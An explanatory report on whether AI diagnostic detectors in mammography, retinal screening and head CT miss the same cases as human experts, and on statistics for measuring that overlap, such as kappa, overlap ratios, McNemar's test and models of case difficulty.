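# Do AI detectors miss the same cases as human experts, and how can the similarity be tested?

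## What it means for a detector and an expert to miss the same case

An AI detector, in this report, is a computer system that analyses an image or a medical record to determine whether a finding is present, such as a tumour on a mammogram or diabetic eye disease on a photograph of the retina. The term here does not refer to software that tries to recognise machine-written text. Radiologists, dermatologists and other specialists make the same decisions by eye. Both detectors and experts miss some findings, and a hospital that wants to use one to check the other needs to know whether they miss them in the same patients, because a detector that misses every tumour the radiologist misses will find no extra ones, however accurate it is on its own.

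McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues compared a detector with six American radiologists on 500 mammograms in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. One woman had a small, irregular mass with microcalcifications (specks of calcium) in her right breast, according to the caption reprinted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. The mass was cancer, and the detector found it but all six radiologists missed it. Another woman had a dense, cancerous mass in the same part of the right breast, which all six radiologists found but the detector missed.

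Now take just one of those radiologists. Once the radiologist and the detector have each given a verdict, every cancer in the set falls into one of four cells:

| | Detector flags the cancer | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader flags the cancer** | Both find it | Only the detector misses |
| **Reader does not flag it** | Only the reader misses | Both miss |

A cancer in the bottom-right cell is a joint miss. Cancers that one of the two finds and the other misses are discordant cases.

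Joint misses are hard to study because the cancer is found only later, by some other means. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers in women whose screening mammograms radiologists had read as negative. The detector gave 8 of these mammograms a low risk score and 10 an intermediate or elevated one, but in 7 of those 10 it marked a different region of the breast from the one with the cancer. The detector therefore shared 8 of the radiologists' 18 misses if any score above low counts as a detection, and 15 if it must also mark the right region. Nine of the cancers were found on MRI, so some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

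### Why equal accuracy can hide different misses

To fill in the four cells, researchers need to know which patients had the disease. They use a reference standard, the best available judgement of who had it, and score both the reader and the detector against it. For their British data, McKinney and colleagues counted a woman as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months of the mammogram, and as negative if a later screen was clear. Every figure below depends on a reference standard, and these standards have faults. For example, a tumour found three years after a mammogram may not have existed when the mammogram was taken.

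Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a reader or detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of negative cases correctly left unflagged. None of these rates shows which cases a reader or detector got wrong. Suppose a reader and two hypothetical detectors, A and B, each miss 20 cancers in the same set of 100. All three have a sensitivity of 80 per cent, even if they miss different cancers.

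| | Detector A finds | Detector A misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader finds** | 80 | 0 |
| **Reader misses** | 0 | 20 |

| | Detector B finds | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader finds** | 60 | 20 |
| **Reader misses** | 20 | 0 |

If the clinic calls back every woman whom either the reader or the detector flags, it still misses 20 cancers with detector A and none with detector B. Real pairs will usually fall somewhere between these two cases. If a reader's and a detector's misses were independent, they would still share a fifth of a fifth, or 4 in 100 cancers, by chance. Statistics such as error consistency correct for this overlap.

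The difference matters most where a detector takes over part of a human check. Britain and many other European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists interpret each screening mammogram. In Britain, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third opinion settles disagreements. McKinney and colleagues simulated a scheme that skipped the second reader whenever the detector agreed with the first. The scheme maintained overall accuracy and cut the second reader's workload by 88 per cent. But if the first reader and the detector both miss a cancer, they agree, so no second reader checks the mammogram.

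To measure cleanly how often a detector and an expert miss the same cases, the two have to judge each case separately. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) staged double readings in which the first reader was a detector about half the time and a radiologist otherwise. The results include 368 readings of a breast with cancer. The second reader missed the cancer in 32 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but in only 13 of the 316 where the first reader had flagged it. Some of the 32 shared misses may have been cancers that were hard to detect. But the second readers could see the first reader's marks, and in other cases the absence of a mark may have reassured them.

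### How experts miss findings

Much of what researchers know about human misses comes from recording where radiologists look. Kundel and Nodine pioneered this work in the 1970s by tracking clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules (small rounded growths). *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the misses into three types. If the reader never fixated on the nodule, the miss was a search error. If the reader's gaze settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, but for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error, meaning the reader had looked at the nodule without picking it out from the background. If the reader looked for longer and still didn't report the nodule, they called it a decision error, reasoning that the reader had noticed something and wrongly dismissed it.

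About 30 per cent of the misses were search errors, 25 per cent recognition errors and 45 per cent decision errors, so in most cases the radiologist had looked at the nodule. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions from other studies, while *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the three as traditionally about equal. The line between recognition and decision errors is imprecise because, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so no single time limit suits them all. Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors make up a larger share in CT, where the reader scrolls through a stack of slices. They cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26 per cent of the lung on average, and the part they searched contained 75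 per cent of the nodules.

Finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another in the same image. This is called satisfaction of search, after the idea that readers stop looking once they have found something, an explanation researchers have disputed for decades. In one experiment on chest X-rays, readers missed more abnormalities when a conspicuous nodule was also present, yet spent just as long on the image. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, revived the original explanation by having people search for faint faces in photographs of forests. Both lay volunteers and working radiologists missed more of the well-hidden faces when the scene also contained an easy one, and those who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face missed the most. The task used forest scenes rather than medical images and put people under time pressure, so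 early stopping is probably one cause among several.

How rare cancer is also affects how often radiologists miss it. In breast screening, roughly 3 women in 1,000 have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1 per cent of the cases they read. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

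Apart from the number of cancers, the two settings also differed in that everyone in the laboratory knew no patient's care depended on the answer. Still, volunteers searching for simple targets also miss more of them when they are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when a target appeared in half the trials, 16 per cent when it appeared in a tenth, and 30 per cent when it appeared in a hundredth. Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change of criterion: when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call an ambiguous spot a target, and they stop searching sooner. The cases that experts miss can therefore change with the setting, so a detector that shares few misses with radiologists in a laboratory might share more, or fewer, with the same radiologists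 at work.

Readers can also miss something large because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known demonstration, in which researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to find nodules in lung CT scans. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* lists studies that used real findings, such as a large breast mass. Expertise seems to offer little protection. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies from several fields and found that 56 per cent of experts missed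 the unexpected object, compared with 62 per cent of novices. The studies were small, and the result is compatible with no difference between the groups.

### How a detector misses findings

Many image detectors are convolutional neural networks, which take in an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sum is large where the local pattern, such as an edge or a bright speck, matches the weights. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, and the last layers combine the results into a score. During training, a program runs the network on images with known verdicts and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the verdicts. Some networks also produce locations. The one used on chest X-rays in *Beyond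 the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) draws boxes around suspicious regions and gives each box a probability.

A detector gives each case a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial system that scores each breast from 0 to 100 per cent. On the vendor's advice, they treated any score above 10 as a recall. A cancer that scored 9 therefore counted as missed and one that scored 11 as detected, although the system had responded to the two almost identically.

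Moving the threshold can greatly change what the same network misses. McKinney and colleagues tried a very high threshold on their British data, so that a flag would nearly always mean cancer. About 86 per cent of the flagged women did have it, but the detector found only 41 per cent of the cancers. With a very low threshold, only about one in 10,000 of the women it cleared had cancer, but it flagged nearly 59 per cent of the healthy women. Any claim about which cases a detector misses must therefore include the threshold. Sossavi and colleagues chose theirs to match the average sensitivity of their radiologists, which makes the misses easier to compare, though the detector raised more false alarms than the radiologists at that setting.

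Some human failures have no obvious counterpart in a detector. A network of this kind processes the whole image every time, so it cannot make a search error in Kundel and Nodine's sense, and it does not stop early after a first find. In *Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists*, an experienced neuroradiologist found 91 per cent of the aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, and the detector found 86 per cent. But the neuroradiologist missed 11 additional aneurysms in patients who already had one, probably through satisfaction of search, and the detector found 8 of them. A network can also give a low score to a tumour unlike anything in its training images, even if a radiologist would spot it at once.

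### Three questions and three positions

Asking whether detectors and experts "miss the same things" could mean asking whether they miss the same cases, whether the findings they miss are equally serious, or whether they miss them for the same reason. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A reader and a detector might have no misses in common and still do patients the same amount of harm. They might also both miss one faint nodule for different reasons, the reader because she never looked at that corner of the lung and the detector because it scored the nodule just under the threshold.

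One view is that detectors and experts miss the same cases because some cases are hard for anybody. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* offers some support. Radiologists looked back at 46 cancers that had surfaced after a negative screen. A detector had given 19 of them a low risk score, and the radiologists judged that 12 of those 19 had shown no sign even in hindsight. However, the same detector gave 17 of the 46 its highest score, which fits the opposing view that detectors and experts miss different cases and so complement each other. Van Winkel and colleagues cautiously favor this second view after examining 26 cancers on which reader and detector had disagreed. They chose those cancers for the disagreement, so their sample cannot show how common it is.

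The remaining position is that overlap in missed cases is weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that language and vision models told to focus on one task often left out dangerous findings that they reported when asked an open question. The omissions resemble the radiologists' failure to report the gorilla, but Shin argues that the cause is probably different, because these models do not have people's limited attention.

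## How to measure the overlap of missed cases

Measuring the overlap between a detector's misses and a human reader's requires four counts: the positive cases, the cases the detector missed, the cases the reader missed, and the cases both missed. The detector's and reader's misses can be calculated from the number of positive cases and the published sensitivities. Counting the cases both missed requires comparing their verdicts case by case.

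Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, made that comparison for a detector of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. They ran the detector on photographs of 1,682 eyes from an Aboriginal health service in Perth. One retina specialist graded the same photographs without seeing the detector's results, and a panel of three specialists set the reference standard. An eye counted as having vision-threatening disease if the panel saw severe or proliferative retinopathy (the two most advanced grades) or signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

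The detector missed 8 eyes with vision-threatening disease, and the specialist missed 7 of those 8. The other counts in the table below are estimates based on the published sensitivities, which were 96.2 per cent for the detector and 84.4 per cent for the specialist. A total of 211 diseased eyes, of which the specialist missed 33, fits both percentages. A figure caption gives the total as 217, which fits neither, perhaps because it includes eyes that the specialist could not grade. A total one or two eyes higher or lower than 211 would hardly change what follows.

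| Reconstructed counts | Detector finds | Detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialist finds** | 177 | 1 | 178 |
| **Specialist misses** | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | 203 | 8 | 211 |

### Why the healthy cases stay out

The table includes only eyes with vision-threatening disease. A detector or a reader can also be wrong about other eyes, but those errors are false alarms, and including them would mix false alarms with misses.

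Error consistency, a widely used measure of shared mistakes, pools all wrong answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to compare people with neural networks at naming the object in a picture. Every picture contained an object, so a wrong answer always meant a failure to recognise it. In screening, it would treat a missed tumour and a false alarm as the same kind of error.

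The retinal study shows how much adding healthy eyes to the calculation can change error consistency, where 0 means chance and 1 means identical mistakes. Error consistency is 0.30 on the diseased eyes alone. The study's specificities imply that, among roughly 1,137 eyes without vision-threatening disease, the detector raised about 48 false alarms and the specialist about 25. Pooling all 1,348 eyes, with the missed eyes unchanged, would give 0.08 if the two shared no false alarms and 0.54 if the detector repeated all 25 of the specialist's.

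Statisticians who study combinations of diagnostic tests model the dependence between tests separately for people with and without the disease. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses a different covariance between two tests for each group. The probability that both tests miss a diseased person is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance for diseased people, so the misses are independent when that covariance is zero. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* also defines the correlation between tests separately for the two groups.

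High overall agreement between the detector and the reader does not show that they miss the same cases. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three detectors for bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 head CT scans. The best one, made by the company Aidoc, agreed with the first radiologist at a kappa of 0.81, which they describe as almost perfect. But the radiologist missed 24 haemorrhages, Aidoc missed 17, and they had only 7 misses in common. The kappa was high because it also counts the scans on which both were right.

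### Calculating the overlap

If the detector and the specialist missed eyes independently, the specialist would miss the same share of the 8 eyes the detector missed as of all eyes, which is 33 out of 211. The expected number of joint misses is therefore 8 × 33 / 211, or 1.25. The observed number is 7, so the overlap ratio is 7 / 1.25, or 5.6.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. If 8 misses and 33 misses fell independently among 211 eyes, the probability of at least 7 joint misses would be about 1 in 100,000 (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

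Several other indices use the same table. In the formulas below, N is the number of positive cases, D the detector's misses, R the reader's misses, J the joint misses and E the expected joint misses.

| Index | Formula | Retinal example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected joint misses | E = D × R / N | 1.25 |
| Overlap ratio | J / E | 5.6 |
| Odds ratio | J × (N − D − R + J) / ((D − J) × (R − J)) | about 48 |
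| Jaccard index | J / (D + R − J) | 0.21 |
| Share of the detector's misses that the reader also missed | J / D | 88% |
| Share of the reader's misses that the detector also missed | J / R | 21% |
| Cohen's kappa | 2 × (J − E) / (D + R − 2E) | 0.30 |

The odds ratio compares the detector's odds of missing an eye that the specialist missed with its odds of missing one that the specialist found. Among the eyes the specialist missed, the detector missed 7 and found 26. Among those the specialist found, it missed 1 and found 177. Dividing 7/26 by 1/177 gives an odds ratio of about 48. Unlike the overlap ratio, the odds ratio has no upper limit, but with so few misses it is very unstable. If the detector had missed one more of the eyes that the specialist found, the odds ratio would have been about 24.

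The Jaccard index is the number of eyes both parties missed divided by the number that at least one of them missed, here 7 out of 34. It runs from 0, for no shared misses, to 1, for identical sets. It doesn't correct for chance, so two observers who each miss most cases will score highly even if they rely on different features.

Cohen's kappa, the statistic behind error consistency, does correct for chance. It usually appears in a longer form than the one in the table:

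kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two parties agreed on an eye if both found the disease or both missed it. They agreed on 184 of the 211 eyes, or 87.2 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues calculate the agreement expected from two independent observers by multiplying the two accuracies, multiplying the two error rates, and adding the results. Here that gives 0.962 × 0.844 + 0.038 × 0.156, or about 81.8 per cent. The observed agreement is 5.4 percentage points higher. Dividing that by the largest possible difference, 18.2 points, gives a kappa of about 0.30.

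### Why the indices seem to disagree

All four numbers are correct, but the overlap ratio of 5.6 and the odds ratio of 48 suggest much more similarity than the Jaccard index of 0.21 and the kappa of 0.30. They seem inconsistent because the specialist missed about four times as many eyes as the detector, including almost all of the eyes the detector missed.

Even if the specialist had missed all 8 eyes that the detector missed, the specialist would still have missed 25 others, so the Jaccard index could not have exceeded 8/33, or 0.24. Kappa is also limited, because Geirhos and colleagues show that agreement can never exceed one minus the difference between the two accuracies. In the retinal example that limit is 88.2 per cent, which puts the highest possible kappa at 0.35. With no joint misses, kappa would have been about −0.07. A kappa of 0.30 therefore looks low against a maximum of 1 but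 is close to the highest value possible here.

Kappa also falls when misses are rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners checked dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18, because both had passed 52 of those 53 eyes. Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the numbers so that both examiners passed 27 eyes and both failed 26. Agreement was still 53 out of 60, but kappa rose to 0.77. Misses are usually the rare outcome in a detector study, so the same arithmetic applies.

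Kowalska and colleagues also discuss an adjusted kappa that removes this effect by doubling the observed agreement and subtracting 1. It is 0.74 for the retinal data, but this is a poor guide to shared misses because almost all of the agreement comes from the 177 eyes that both parties found. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting the highest possible kappa beside the ordinary one, which is more useful here.

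The two shares, J / D and J / R, avoid much of this trouble because they show separately how much the detector and the specialist could each add to the other, which a single overlap number can't do. Suppose a clinic refers any eye that either of them flags. Adding this specialist to the detector would catch only 1 of the detector's 8 misses, while adding the detector to the specialist would catch 26 of the specialist's 33.

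The brain-scan study shows how misleading a single index can be. The next table compares the retinal example with two of the detectors that Järlevi and colleagues tested against their first radiologist. These are Aidoc and a detector they call AI-B because its maker asked for anonymity. AI-B missed 64 of the 176 haemorrhages.

| | Retinal detector | Aidoc | AI-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's misses | 8 | 17 | 64 |
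| Reader's misses | 33 | 24 | 24 |
| Joint misses | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Overlap ratio | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Odds ratio | 48 | 5.8 | 18 |
| Jaccard index | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Share of detector's misses shared | 88% | 41% | 33% |
| Share of reader's misses shared | 21% | 29% | 88% |
| Kappa (highest possible) | 0.30 (0.35) | 0.26 (0.81) | 0.35 (0.43) |

The retinal detector and Aidoc have the same Jaccard index and nearly the same kappa. But the retinal detector missed only one case that human experts found, whereas Aidoc missed 10 haemorrhages that the radiologist found. The kappas are similar only because their maximum possible values are so different.

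AI-B missed 88 per cent of the haemorrhages that the radiologist missed, but some of this overlap reflects AI-B's poor overall performance rather than a shared difficulty with particular scans. AI-B missed 36 per cent of all haemorrhages, so it would have shared about 9 of the radiologist's 24 misses by chance. Its overlap ratio is also lower than Aidoc's, although its kappa is higher. The overlap ratio cannot exceed one divided by the larger of the two miss rates, which is 2.75 for AI-B, so a detector that misses many cases cannot have a high ratio.

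Anyone comparing overlap across studies should therefore look for the four counts, because readers can use them to calculate whichever index suits their question.

### How certain the estimate is

In the retinal example, the detector missed 8 cases, and the specialist missed 7 of the same cases. If the misses are independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the shared proportion runs from 47 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Eight cases can be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the overlap, but they are too few to show whether the specialist shares half of the detector's misses or nearly all of them.

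*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) recommends bootstrapping to put an interval around kappa. A program draws 211 eyes at random from the original 211, putting each one back before the next draw, so some eyes come up more than once and others not at all. Each eye keeps both of its verdicts. The program calculates kappa for the new sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

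These intervals are wide. Klein and colleagues simulated data with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 cases. For the retinal example, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval from roughly 0.12 to 0.48. The formula is only approximate with so few misses, but the interval is wide enough that a second study could easily report a kappa of 0.2 or 0.4 without contradicting the first.

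High accuracy also makes kappa harder to interpret and estimate. If one party makes no mistakes, there are no joint misses and none are expected, so kappa is zero regardless of the other party's errors. This does not show that the two err independently, because one of them has no errors to compare. Bootstrapping has the same problem when misses are rare. If the retinal detector had missed 3 eyes instead of 8, about one resample in 20 would contain none of them and give a kappa of zero. Klein and colleagues found that such samples make estimates too low when accuracy is near 100 per cent and there are few cases. They suggest using at least 1,000 cases and an accuracy of about 75 per cent, and no higher than 90. Screening studies rarely have that many positive cases, and clinics would not want a detector that misses a quarter of them.

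Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading of kappa, based on hypothetical copying. One party copies the other's result, hit or miss, on some cases and performs independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, kappa equals the proportion copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa equals that proportion multiplied by a factor that depends on who copies whom. For the retinal data, the kappa of 0.30 would result if the detector copied the specialist on 21 per cent of the eyes, or if the specialist copied the detector on 75 per cent. These figures differ because the detector and the specialist have unequal accuracies, which also explains the two very different shares.

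These calculations treat the 211 eyes as independent, but the photographs came from 864 patients, most of whom contributed both eyes. A person's two eyes tend to have similar disease, and the same cataract or unsteady gaze may spoil both photographs. If some of the 7 joint misses are pairs of eyes from the same patient, they provide less evidence than 7 independent misses would. Kowalska and colleagues warn that ignoring this correlation makes intervals too narrow and p-values too small, and their warning applies to the Fisher result above. Bootstrapping whole patients rather than single eyes would keep the pairs together. Using one eye per patient also works but discards much of the data.

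### Errors in the reference standard, and what counts as a miss

A shared miss may also come from a mistake in the reference standard. If the panel wrongly labels a healthy eye as diseased, a good detector and a good specialist will both call it healthy, and the table will record a joint miss. In 6 of the detector's 8 misses, the panel had diagnosed macular oedema from a single flat photograph. Chia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check for the swelling with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. If 3 of the 7 joint misses were healthy eyes, kappa would fall from 0.30 to about 0.20.

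The opposite error happens when researchers examine only the cases that somebody flagged. Järlevi and colleagues counted a scan as negative, without rechecking it, if two radiologists and all three detectors had cleared it. A haemorrhage that all five missed would therefore be left out of the table, although it is the clearest possible joint miss. If five of the 3,517 cleared scans contained such a haemorrhage, including them would raise the kappa between Aidoc and the first radiologist from 0.26 to 0.39.

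The definition of a miss also matters. The retinal detector graded 7 of its 8 missed eyes as moderate retinopathy, which still calls for a referral, though a less urgent one, and the eighth as mild. A clinic that only wants to know who needs to see a specialist would count one of these eyes as missed.

Chia and colleagues also counted misses at this lower cut-off, where an eye was positive if it had at least moderate retinopathy or signs of macular oedema. The detector missed 7 eyes, and the specialist also missed 4 of them. The specialist's sensitivity was 87.1 per cent, so we would expect about 0.9 joint misses by chance. The overlap ratio is therefore 4.4, still well above chance. The share of the detector's misses that the specialist also missed drops from 88 to 57 per cent, but with numbers this small, two or three borderline eyes account for the whole change.

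### Why McNemar's test answers a different question

Studies that compare a detector with a human expert on the same cases often report McNemar's test. A significant result means that the two miss different numbers of cases, but the test doesn't measure how many missed cases they have in common.

The test uses only the discordant cases. In the retinal example, the detector alone missed 1 eye and the specialist alone missed 26. If their miss rates were equal, each discordant eye would be equally likely to have been missed by the detector or the specialist. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* describes the exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A split of 1 to 26 is extremely unlikely, and Chia and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001.

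That calculation doesn't use the joint misses. If the detector and the specialist had shared none of their misses instead of seven, the split would have been 8 to 33 and the p-value about 0.0001, which the paper could still have reported as "p<0.001".

When a detector and a reader have equal miss rates, McNemar's test finds no difference between them, whether or not they miss the same cases. Hypothetical detector A, described earlier, shared all of the reader's misses, so the discordant cases split 0 to 0. Detector B shared none, and the discordant cases split 20 to 20.

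Some published tables have enough data to run the test but not to measure the overlap. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* lists the readings on which a detector and consultants in Singapore disagreed. In 157 readings the detector was right and the consultant missed a cancer, and in 66 the consultant was right and the detector missed one. The consultants clearly missed more. But a list of disagreements leaves out the cancers that both missed, so it doesn't provide the joint count needed to measure the overlap.

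Kowalska and colleagues suggest using McNemar's test as a check on kappa, because a significant result indicates that the two parties' error rates differ, which may limit how high kappa can go. Anyone who runs the test should also separate positive from negative cases, as Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* when they compared ways of combining a detector with retina specialists.

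### Comparing the detector with a second reader

Every index so far compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance, which is easy to exceed. Some tumours are faint and others are obvious, so any two competent observers will share more misses than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

Suppose that 20 of 100 cancers are hard and 80 are easy. A reader and a detector each have an 80 per cent chance of missing any hard cancer and a 5 per cent chance of missing any easy one, and neither influences the other. Each misses 20 cancers on average. The simple formula gives an expected 4 joint misses, but the true average is 13, nearly all of them among the hard cancers. The overlap ratio is more than 3 and kappa is 0.56, even though the two are independent on each case, because the same cancers are hard for both.

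A more direct test compares the misses the detector shares with human readers to the misses the readers share with one another. Several readers and the detector judge every positive case independently. The researcher calculates kappa, or another index, for every pair of readers and for the detector with each reader. If the detector's values fall within the range of the reader pairs, its misses resemble a reader's about as closely as another reader's do. If they fall below that range, the detector misses cases that people tend to find, or finds cases that people tend to miss. Bootstrapping the cases, with the same resample for every pair, gives an interval for the difference between the detector's values and those of the reader pairs. Geirhos and colleagues used this kind of comparison for object recognition and found that people's mistakes resembled one another's far more than they resembled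 a neural network's.

The retinal study cannot provide this baseline, because only one specialist graded each photograph apart from the panel. The specialist missed 7 of the 8 eyes that the detector missed, but a second specialist might have shared as many of those misses, or fewer.

The brain-scan study had two human readings of every scan. The second radiologists missed 8 haemorrhages, all among the 24 that the first radiologists missed. The resulting kappa was 0.46, the highest possible with those miss rates. Aidoc's kappa was 0.26 with the first radiologists and 0.10 with the second. Aidoc's misses therefore overlapped less with the radiologists' than the two groups of radiologists' misses did with each other, but the comparison is suggestive at best. The second reading took place within a few days of the first, as part of the hospital's routine, and the second radiologist may well have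 known what the first had reported. As in Sossavi and colleagues' staged double readings, that knowledge may have added to the shared misses and so raised the human baseline.

Baek and colleagues avoided that weakness. Two of them work for the company that makes the detector, but their three retina specialists labelled 6,904 photographs without seeing the detector's answers or one another's initial answers. The kappas between pairs of specialists ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy and from 0.54 to 0.74 for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. These kappas cover all verdicts rather than misses alone, so they are not yet the right baseline, but they show that agreement between specialists depends heavily on the disease.

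The baseline also depends on who the readers are. In the same study, 14.2 per cent of the photographs showed macular degeneration by the reference standard, but individual specialists diagnosed it in 7.8 to 17.4 per cent. The specialist with the lowest rate could therefore have found at most 55 per cent of the positive cases. A detector would share many misses with that specialist, regardless of which kinds of cases it tends to miss. Of the 67 photographs with macular degeneration that the detector missed, the number in which both specialists in a pair found the disease ranged from 2 to 20, depending on the pair.

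Readers can differ even more than that. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, seven reviewers looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Their sensitivities, judged against the majority, ranged from 12.5 to 100 per cent, although only 8 recordings were positive. The reviewer who missed nothing would have a kappa of zero with every colleague. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* averages the agreement between its radiologists' verdicts across all pairs. A single number is convenient but hides this kind of spread.

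The baseline is fair only if the detector and the human readers are about equally accurate. If two radiologists each miss 15 per cent of cancers and a detector misses 4 per cent, the kappa between the radiologists can reach 1, but the kappa between the detector and either radiologist cannot come close. Klein and colleagues point out that this limit favoured the human pairs in earlier object-recognition work. One remedy is to adjust the detector's threshold until it misses about as many cases as the readers do, as Sossavi and colleagues did for mammograms. Another is to report each kappa beside its highest possible value.

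The readers who provide the baseline should not also decide which cases were positive. In Baek and colleagues' study, any photograph that all three specialists called negative was also negative in the reference standard, so no photograph could count as missed by all three. That rule removes the hardest cases and makes the specialists' misses look less alike than they are. One way to reduce the problem is to judge each reviewer against a majority that excludes that reviewer, as the seizure study also did.

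Failing to find a significant difference between a detector and human experts does not show that they are similar. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* compared a detector's agreement with senior radiologists to mid-level radiologists' agreement with senior radiologists on whether rectal cancer had spread into nearby veins. The difference was not significant (p = 0.074), but a larger study might have found a significant one.

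Researchers use a stricter approach to show that two methods are interchangeable. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, doctors measured an angle in children's hips on two kinds of X-ray. The X-rays would count as interchangeable only if switching between them added variation that was reliably below 3 degrees, a limit set in advance. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* applied the same idea to software and three doctors who estimated children's bone age. For missed cases, researchers would decide beforehand how far the detector's overlap with readers may fall below the readers' overlap with one another. They would claim resemblance only if the whole confidence interval for that difference stayed within the limit.

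## The case that machines and experts miss the same cases

Machines and experts may miss the same cases because some images give both of them little to go on. A tumour may be tiny or faint, dense tissue may hide it, or the camera may have been out of focus. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, argue that the dermatoscopic images (magnified pictures of marks on the skin) that both networks and dermatologists fail on are ambiguous in themselves. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, conclude that cancers radiologists find hard to locate are hard for detectors too. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), writing about doctors and language models in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, add that an ambiguous case may lead both to fail "by different routes". On this view, a detector and an expert could share many misses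 even if they were otherwise very different.

### How difficulty alone produces shared misses

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of shared failures in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority's answer. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and failed independently, they would fail together on one in a million. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this estimate was too optimistic. Their model defines an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers in some population whose programs would fail on it.

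The same model works for people who read mammograms. Suppose a proportion d of radiologists would miss a particular tumour. Two radiologists picked at random and working separately will both miss it with probability d × d. The joint miss rate for a whole set of tumours is therefore the average of d². The average of a set of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values spread:

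joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of case difficulty

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero if every case is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint miss rate above the product. Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions fail independently only if difficulty is the same for almost every input.

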